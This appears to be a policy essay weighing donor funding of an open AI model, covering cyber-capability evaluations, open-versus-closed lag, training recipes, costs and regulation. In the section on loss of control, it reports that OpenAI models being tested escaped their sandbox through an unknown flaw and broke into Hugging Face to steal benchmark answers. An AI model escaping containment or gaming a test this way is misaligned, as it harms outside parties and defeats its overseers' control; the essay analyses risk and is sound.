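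AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete AISI's second range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

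Nobody defended these networks, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. AISI therefore spent five months building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which had automatic protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

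Zero Energy had no security staff to respond, an important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI calls the models' results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks a better setup or a larger budget would improve them.

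All of these are closed models, and the open ones are well behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to about step 11 and then stalled. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the latest closed models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so closed models are no longer the only ones to have done so.

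The gap was wider on a test of writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break in. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models achieved it on an average of 20, according to TechInformed.

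An open model also gives the public more dangerous capability than a closed model with the same test score. AISI tests closed models with their safeguards off, so its results show what someone could do after getting past those safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer can do. With an open model, everyone gets roughly what the testers got, and Kimi K3 helped the testers write exploits without refusing. Sceptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That is somewhat reassuring about releasing such a model behind safeguards and monitoring, but it is weak evidence that publishing its weights would be safe.

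A new open model as strong as Kimi K3 would do little for attackers who already have Kimi K3, unless it were cheaper or easier to adapt. Price matters because attackers can try many targets and need only some attempts to work. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

A stronger open model would be a bigger problem. While the best hacking models stay closed, defenders with access to them have some months to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. A donor who funded an open model more capable than existing ones would shorten that time.

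### Defenders use open models too

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems through a malicious dataset. The agent had stolen credentials and spread across several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

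The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the attack, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest here, but this is good evidence that open models can help defenders in a way closed models currently don't. The company also said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions. However, teams would need that access before an attack, and some would still not want to send their data to another company.

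Nvidia cited the incident when it announced an alliance with 36 other companies to share open models and defensive tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good but disputed that openness generally helps defenders more than attackers. He said that where attackers have a strong advantage, openness was at least as likely to help them more, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the matter, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Nvidia and Anthropic each took a position that suits their own business.

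The balance between attackers and defenders probably varies with the task. Reading logs helps defenders far more than attackers, while a working exploit is most useful to whoever acts first. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the defenders at Hugging Face, so a donor-funded model of similar strength would have added little for them, and it would add little for attackers too.

### When nobody intends the harm

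The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model on a hacking benchmark, with their safeguards off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one program that connected them to the outside and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. Help Net Security notes that no human told them how to solve the problem.

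This is an example of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it. It happened with closed models inside a leading company, so keeping weights private does not always prevent it. Hugging Face itself had to stop the intrusion, but OpenAI could trace the activity to its own models. If an open model did the same on a private server, investigators would first have to find out who was running it, and stopping that copy would not stop the others.

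A malicious user can pick the best tool available, so a second tool of the same quality makes little difference to misuse. But any widely used model can cause accidents, and two models with equal test scores may behave quite differently when they hit an obstacle. Kimi K3's existence is therefore weak evidence about how safe it would be for thousands of people to run a new model as an autonomous agent.

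A new model could also reduce the risk if people used it instead of a model that had been tested less. A safety donor would have good reason to pay for testing the new model, but couldn't stop users from removing its safety training or giving it more access than it should have.

Today's open models are less capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, which makes a similar escape less likely. But test results are only a rough guide to whether a model could escape. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy test, yet it was one of the two models that got out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

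## What training know-how does a fully open release pass on?

A fully open release also helps other developers train their own models. Ai2's *Olmo 3* report (2025) is a good guide to how much it helps, because it describes many of the tests behind the final training recipe.

### What Ai2 published with Olmo 3

Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its filters removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and text that was too short or repetitive, which left about 38.8 billion documents. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, which the team sorted into 24 topics and 20 quality levels.

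To decide how much of each topic to use, the team then trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixes of data and measured how well they did. It used the results to predict the best mix, which contained far more science and software than the web does. It also discarded the worst pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times.

Another developer can skip all this by downloading the finished mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Its web pages only run to the end of 2024, so it will slowly go out of date, but the filtering code also works on newer pages. The developer doesn't get the staff's sense of when a method will stop working. For example, Ai2 tried its optimised proportions again in midtraining, a short later stage with higher-quality data, and found them no better than the natural ones.

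Failed experiments are useful to outsiders as well. For midtraining, Ai2 considered 25 sources of maths data, ran 80 tests on them and kept five sources. In a standard test, it trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens from one source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Ai2 also tested five kinds of synthetic data (text written by a model) from one of Nvidia's collections, and four did worse than ordinary text.

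When the team left the special markers that separate chat turns in its midtraining data, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 49 to 0. The model could still do maths, but it had started putting the markers in its answers, and the scoring software couldn't read answers that contained them. Anyone who ran into this failure without warning would have found it very confusing.

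Repeating all 80 maths tests would cost only about $58,000 if each used 10 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model. This assumes the training speed Ai2 reports, which works out to about 29,000 chip-hours, and a price of $2 an hour. So the release mainly saves another developer the staff time that went into making the datasets and choosing what to test. Ai2 tested five candidate mixes for the whole midtraining stage but reported on only three.

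Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter model used a peak learning rate twice as high as its 7-billion-parameter model. The team calls this unintuitive and explains it partly by the larger batches of text in each update. Knowing the learning rate saves other developers from searching for it if their model is similar, but a different size or network design may need a new search. Olmo 3 kept most of the settings of Olmo 2. Ai2 had already published the code, data, checkpoints and logs for that model, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes, so experienced readers learned less from this part of the new release.

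The training logs show how the prediction error fell during a healthy run. Another team can compare its own run with them and notice a problem early, but it still has to find the cause.

Post-training involves more trial and error. Ai2 says the theory is less developed, so it ran each stage several times with different settings. Other developers can now use its example answers, its problems for reinforcement learning, and code that Ai2 says made this training four times as fast. They also know that longer training improves the model. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, and the model gained more than 5 points on a maths competition test and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $226,000, and the next developer will have a good idea of the likely gains before spending the money.

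Intermediate checkpoints save the most compute, because a developer can start from one and skip the training that came before it. They mainly help people who want a variant of the same model, since a company that wants a much larger model usually has to pretrain it from scratch.

Some of the know-how is never written down. The team used an algorithm to group its benchmarks, then moved several between groups by hand. It also read many examples to tune the software that removes test questions from the training data. The people who made these choices can make similar ones for a new model, and many of them now work at Microsoft.

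### How published methods reached Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American start-up, shows what a smaller company can do with other developers' publications. It adapted open models for customers before pretraining larger models of its own, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all-in on open models*. Its largest model, Trinity Large, is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as in Ai2's finished mix.

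*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits other developers for much of the model's design. The basic arrangement of its sub-networks and parts of its method for splitting text into tokens came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team took the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, from another group's published work.

Arcee AI also borrowed from Olmo 3. To teach Trinity Large to handle long documents, the team used a large amount of text extracted from PDFs, including one of Ai2's own PDF datasets. It credits the idea to Ai2's data mix. Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, and Arcee's *The Trinity Manifesto* gave January 2026 as the release date for Trinity Large, so Arcee used both the idea and the data within about two months.

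This is direct evidence that a fully open release helped another company train a model, though only modestly. Most of what Arcee borrowed came from papers and technical reports. DeepSeek publishes those with its weights but keeps its training data private, so Arcee could have learned the same things even if nobody had published a fully open model.

The published methods also weren't enough to make the training work. In Arcee's first few attempts, the model sent more and more of its text to some sub-networks until others collapsed, and it stopped improving. The team made a few changes that each helped for a while. Because time was short, it then made six more at once, including a new way of balancing the load between sub-networks, and the training became stable. A bug had set one of the six to zero, so it can't have been responsible. Sirovatka and colleagues never had time to test which of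 the others were necessary. Another developer can copy all the changes, but nobody knows which ones a different model would need.

The spread of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Ai2 named in its Tülu 3 post-training recipes, is harder to trace. Arcee used verifiable rewards for part of Trinity Large's post-training, but Sirovatka and colleagues name the software they used for this stage, not Tülu 3. Ai2's publication may have made the method easier to adopt. But o1 was already out, and there is no good evidence that Arcee would have missed the method without Ai2's publication.

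### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also train a new model on an existing model's answers without knowing how that model was trained. Arcee did this with instructions written by stronger models. The developers of another model, Inkling, used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3.

Ai2 did the same for Olmo 3, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write worked reasoning for its midtraining data. It also liked a maths dataset that another group had made by having Meta's Llama rewrite web pages, but Llama's licence placed restrictions on the result. Ai2 made its own version with just the same prompt, the same kind of public web pages and a good open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3, to rewrite them. This version raised the score on a maths test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original, though Ai2's dataset was also larger.

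Others can learn from closed models in this way too. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic can try to block such extraction, but the developer of an open-weight model can't. The files that come with published weights also reveal parts of the design. Arcee's team noted that two of xAI's Grok models used the same scaling setting the team had chosen.

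Publishing only the weights of a donor-funded model would still pass on some of the skill that went into it, because other developers can learn from the model's answers. Publishing everything would also give them information they can't easily get that way, such as where the best data came from and which experiments failed.

### How much money a recipe could save

Ai2 estimates that copying the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model exactly would cost about $2.75 million in computing, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the cost of the research that produced the recipe.

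The computing bill for a new model consists of the final training run and the experiments that lead up to it. If the final run costs *F* and makes up a share *r* of the bill, the experiments cost *F*(1 − *r*)/*r*. A recipe that replaces a share *s* of the experiments saves *s* times that amount.

The best public figures for *r* are rough. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. Those documents included projections for the last months of the year, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over time. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of the models OpenAI released made up 9.6% of that spending. It gives similar estimates of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese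 companies, based on their stock market listing documents.

Trinity Large offers an estimate of what a training run costs. Arcee trained it for about $20 million over 33 days, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look*. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a total of about 1.6 million chip-hours, so $20 million would mean paying over $12 per chip-hour. At the $5 an hour used for Olmicro earlier, pretraining would cost about $8 million, so the $20 million probably also covers salaries, data and Arcee's other models.

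The table shows how much a recipe would save under three sets of assumptions. In the first two, the final run costs the whole $20 million, and the company spends as much on experiments, relative to that run, as OpenAI or MiniMax. In the third, the final run costs $8 million and everything else Arcee paid for counts as experiments.

| Share of experiments replaced | $20M run, OpenAI's ratio | $20M run, MiniMax's ratio | $8M run, $20M in total |
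|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $19M | $7M | $1M |
| 25% | $47M | $17M | $3M |
| 50% | $94M | $34M | $6M |

OpenAI's ratio doesn't fit Arcee. It would imply $188 million of experiments, when The Decoder reports that $20 million was already about half of the venture capital Arcee had raised. Much of OpenAI's spending also went to basic research and to models it never released, which a later company can mostly skip. Arcee could run far fewer experiments partly because so much was already public.

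The last column is therefore the best guide to what one more recipe would save a company like Arcee. Even those figures are probably too high, because the company would still have to pay salaries and most of the data costs. The savings would be larger for a company with a bigger research budget. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million.

Nobody seems to have measured how many experiments a published recipe replaces. If published recipes saved followers a lot, followers should spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu find this for MiniMax but not for Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Arcee's failed first runs are another reason to doubt the higher rows of the table, at least when the new model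 is much larger than the published one or has a different design.

A company might also spend the savings on a larger final run. In the last column, replacing a quarter of the experiments would pay for a final run more than a third larger. With OpenAI's ratio, it would pay for one more than three times as large.

### Does it matter that the project would be behind?

In his 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Nick Bostrom distinguished openness about science, source code and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good. His worry that openness could make the race to develop AI closer applied mainly to science and source code.

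A fully open release includes the data and code for safety training, along with everything a competitor needs to train the rest of the model. Bostrom wrote about openness before the era of large language models, and data has probably become more important since. Training code is now easy to find, while Ai2 put a great deal of its effort into deciding what text to use.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks an open-weight release is bad if it leaks substantial state-of-the-art advances that the other most relevant developers don't already know about. He doesn't find this concern very decisive at the moment, since most AI companies leak a lot anyway, but says it could be important in some cases.

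A nonprofit working several months behind the leading companies would seldom have an advance they lack, but it could do harm by rediscovering a method they keep secret and publishing it. Everyone behind the leaders could then learn the method, and a careful company at the front would have less time to test its models before others caught up. Reasoning models are a partial example. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and within months both Ai2 and DeepSeek had published methods for similar training. DeepSeek's model was much stronger than Ai2's, so the secret would have become public without a nonprofit's help.

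Greenblatt's test is also hard to apply from outside the frontier labs. Ai2 presents several of its data methods as new, including a way of updating a data mix that takes little compute when a new source is added. OpenAI may have been doing this for years, and Ai2 has no way to check. A donor-funded team would have the same problem each time it found a method that worked unusually well.

Scott Alexander has become less worried about openness since 2015. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan didn't know how much computing and training would matter. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone with a copy become a leading laboratory. Instead, people who have the weights can use a model but not improve on it.

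That is too strong if taken literally. Researchers have turned ordinary models into reasoning models with 1,000 examples, and the extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 cost about as much as a small flat. But Alexander is right that these improvements don't make anyone a competitor to OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. That is 2,500 times what Arcee spent.

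His argument is less reassuring about a fully open release, because some of the companies and states that download it will already have the computing power.

### Who would gain most

The leading companies would probably gain least, since they already know how to train much stronger models, unless the release included a method that was new to them. A method that saved OpenAI 1% of its $50 billion would be worth $500 million, far more than any smaller company could save with it. A safety donor worried about speeding up the frontier should therefore look hardest at whatever the team thinks it has invented, and worry less about good documentation of standard practice.

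Mid-sized companies such as Arcee, MiniMax and Z.ai would probably gain most from learning standard practice. They can pay for a large training run but not for hundreds of millions of dollars of experiments. All three release open-weight models, so if a donor-funded recipe helped one of them, that company would probably release a stronger open model, or the same one a little sooner. The recipe would be much less likely to improve the best closed models.

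The benefit to states is harder to judge, because a government with a secret programme would not say which recipes it used. A state with chips and money but few experienced researchers is in much the same position as a mid-sized company. A secret programme may benefit more, since it can't recruit openly or ask other developers for help. It would still have to deal with the kind of failure Arcee had, possibly without anyone who had seen one before.

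Small groups can't afford to pretrain a model near the frontier, but they could use the post-training data and checkpoints to adapt the donor-funded one. Arcee has published an early checkpoint of Trinity Large, saved before the training stages that typically introduce instruction data. VentureBeat describes it as a starting point for companies that want to do their own alignment training. Someone with worse intentions could start from the same checkpoint and skip the alignment training.

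## What open models would exist without the donors' money?

The usual defence of releasing a new open model is that anyone can already download others just as strong. In December 2026, this is true of weights if the new model is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Comparable training data and recipes, however, are mostly not public. A large training run also takes many months to plan and finish, so a donor has to guess which open models will exist when the new one is released.

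### The strongest open models in December 2026

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after it began selling access to the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model has about 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December.

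Most of the scores below come from the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, which covers seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. Amazon left out DeepSeek, so its score comes from Moonshot's results, as reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The professional work scores are from AutomationBench-AA, an independently run leaderboard. Amazon wrote and ran the coding tasks itself. It keeps them out of its training data, but it had reason to choose tasks that suit its own model.

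| Model | Developer and source of money | What it publishes | Professional work | Amazon's coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China), private investors | Weights | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US), own revenue | Weights | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China), private company | Weights, technical reports | 66.6 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China), stock market investors | Weights | 62.2 | 44.3 |
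| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France), private investors | Weights | 57.8 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US), own revenue | Weights | 49.7 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US), own revenue | Weights, recipe, part of the data | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, for comparison | Anthropic (US) | No weights | 76.4 | 78.7 |

Companies paid for all of these models, and they have far more money than the donors who have supported open models so far. Mistral raised $3.3 billion in September (*Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026), more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on all its causes this year.

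A donor-funded model could still add something without beating Kimi's scores, because Kimi is hard to run. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even after compression to four bits per parameter, which is more than two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each can hold. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below it. Many more people could run a model with Kimi's ability at a tenth of its size.

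### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones run from about two months to seven. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between an open model's release and the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score on 1 September. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The strongest American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

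In Raschka's earlier figures, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so it did not narrow steadily over those two years. The lag is also sensitive to small differences in score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Ergo 323, yet their lags differ by 84 days. Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so an open model that just beats an old closed one can look months more advanced than one that falls just short of it.

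Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Mozilla reports an average gap of 8 points on this index, or about four months, and a gap of 5 points on 1 September.

Mozilla's own estimate is that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It fitted growth curves to time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open one. If the closed model manages 12 hours, the open one manages about seven.

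In the same fit, the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up with closed models in about eleven months. A simplified fit to a few models can't support that forecast, particularly when open developers learn so much from closed models' answers.

In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks, the only tasks it measured. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives AISI's range for 2025 as six to ten months, so open models have been catching up on these tasks.

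The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task, which these averages don't show. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but gets only about half of Fable's score on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work (35.7 to 70.2). On Amazon's longest software tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scores 20.5, and Fable 5.2 scores 72.6. There is still hardly any gap in biological knowledge. In Moonshot's results on the BioMysteryBench test, three open and three closed models score within three points of each other.

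Some of the lag is deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. It reports that the released model solves 81% of the problems in one of its internal security tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Removing the data did little to keep the ability rare, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 85.7% on the same test. Mistral gave Large 4 three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, partly to improve its defensive cybersecurity. A donor who left cybersecurity data in the training set could end up releasing the best open model for hacking, even if the model was only average at everything else.

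### Strong models with full recipes are much rarer

K2 Horizon (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2) came out in September 2026 and has up to 375 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the largest Olmo 3. Its developers published the data, code and checkpoints. Earlier models in the K2 series came from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, so public money probably paid for this one too.

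It is hard to tell how close K2 Horizon is to the open frontier. It has about a seventh of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, but size is a poor guide to ability, and Amazon did not include K2 Horizon in its comparison. A donor should have someone run K2 Horizon on Amazon's tests before paying for another model of its size, because it may already give researchers much of what they need and competitors much of what they could copy.

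Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models with their training recipes and the part of the data it has the right to share. In Amazon's comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra is far behind the other open models, scoring 3.7 on DeepSWE and zero on four of the twelve tests. It trails on all twelve tests behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Amazon counts as the previous generation of closed models.

Scores that close to zero are a little suspicious. A model can fail this kind of test because it can't work with the software around it, much as stray markers once took Olmo's score on school maths to zero. Nemotron is much closer to Kimi on GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, where it gets 78.7 to Kimi's 89.0. But Nemotron also does badly at long tasks on the independent leaderboards. On Briefcase-AA, which uses the Elo rating scale from chess, Nemotron gets 879 and Kimi 1,672. Under the standard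 Elo formula, Kimi would win about 99 of every 100 comparisons.

So unless K2 Horizon turns out to be much stronger than its size suggests, nobody has published a full recipe for a model near the open frontier. A donor who paid for one would give both safety researchers and rival developers something new.

Other funders seem unlikely to fill this gap soon. Ai2's OMAI budget would cover only about a sixth of the yearly cost of one 10,000-chip cluster. Governments could pay for more. The US Department of Energy has started a Genesis Open Models Initiative, but *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes it as promoting open-weight models, which can be released without their training data.

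### Why companies give weights away

Chinese developers have good commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, says that publishing attracts investors and recruits, and that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may buy more from its cloud business. Chinese companies are also short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve some of those users. Moonshot's licence lets it share in the income from this, because anyone who sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and bills more than $20 million a year must sign an agreement with Moonshot.

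Amazon sells access to Ergo through its own cloud, where the model runs on Amazon's chips, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Mistral sells an alternative to dependence on American suppliers, which became more attractive in June 2026, when the US temporarily restricted access to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

None of this commits a company to publishing its next model. This spring Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, and its new Qwen4-Max is closed too, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Moonshot hopes to go public in Hong Kong early next year after raising money at a valuation of about $50 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Its new shareholders may well ask why it gives away its main product. The Manhattan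 Institute complains that American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. Hedlin notes that some open developers struggle to raise capital because investors find companies that give away their weights less attractive.

If one company stopped publishing open models, the effect would probably be small. Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay available, and Amazon, which plans to train larger models, might surpass it within months.

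A general retreat from open releases would matter much more to a donor. Suppose no company released an open model stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a donor-funded model came out in December 2027, four months behind the best closed model. Kimi would be about 15 months behind by then, so the donor's model would advance the open frontier by about 11 months. If companies kept releasing open models at their present pace, the same model would hardly advance it.

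### The American dispute over restrictions

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI backed it later. According to Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, the letter argues that open weights spare smaller companies the cost of training from scratch and spread the gains from AI beyond a few firms. It asks lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". It also defends distillation as a normal engineering method and says the law should target only unlawful copying from closed models.

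The letter is good evidence that much of the industry would fight a ban. It is weaker evidence about what companies will release, since Google and OpenAI supported the letter while keeping their best models closed.

Anthropic did not back the letter. The company accuses several Chinese developers of copying Claude's abilities through distillation and stripping out the safeguards. In a June letter to a Senate committee, it alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. Alibaba denied it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has similarly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3.

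If these accusations are right, open models are strong partly because closed companies failed to stop the copying, and better defences would leave open models further behind closed ones. A donor-funded team could hardly use fraudulent accounts, so it might struggle to match Moonshot even with the same budget. Its model would then be more likely to be behind the best open models than ahead of them.

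The US government considered banning open weights over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In early September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attacks the bill as a double standard, but even it doesn't mention a ban in the bill.

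Some proposals would go further and increase the supply of open models. The Manhattan Institute wants the leading American companies to get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards for performance and safety. Under either plan, a donor would have little reason to pay for weights. Neither plan centres on training data or checkpoints, so those would still be worth funding.

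A ban remains possible. Hedlin, who opposes one, cites a prediction that it will come "before too long". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. It is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under a ban, an American donor could pay for a model and then be unable to publish it. Attackers would keep the Chinese weights they had already downloaded, so the ban would hinder the donor more than the attackers.

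### China could cut off the supply

China's Commerce Ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in July. The talks covered both open and closed models but reached no decision, and any limits might apply only to future models.

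Nine days after that report, Xi Jinping gave a speech calling for more open source and for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He finds it more plausible that officials would clamp down if open models became good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests. If so, China would be most likely to stop releasing strong open models when they had become most dangerous, and a donor who had already started a training run could end up supplying the replacement.

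*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, in Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, suggested two warning signs: companies keeping back top models they would previously have published, and open models with limits required by the government. Neither has clearly appeared. Alibaba's move to closed models began before the July talks and looks like a business decision. Moonshot did remove cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there is no sign that the government told it to.

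American chip controls could also slow Chinese releases. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for American companies (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Days later, the US blacklisted one of Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiaries. Alibaba calls the decision erroneous (The Business Times, *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). A government panel has also approved blacklisting DeepSeek. In June, the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

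If these measures work, future Chinese models will be weaker or arrive later. A donor-funded run on American chips would not face these limits, so it would have a better chance of producing the world's strongest open model, whether or not the donor wanted that.

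## Does the existence of comparable models make a new release safe?

The existence of comparable open models is a good defence of a new release when the new model is clearly weaker than those models at everything dangerous. When the models are close, the defence depends on tests that may be too imprecise to show which is more dangerous. The defence also hardly applies to the training know-how in a fully open release.

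### How to assess marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step method for assessing it. The 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which publish open models. The paper works through two examples, one of which is making fake sexual images of people without their consent.

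1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who target public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People had long done this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
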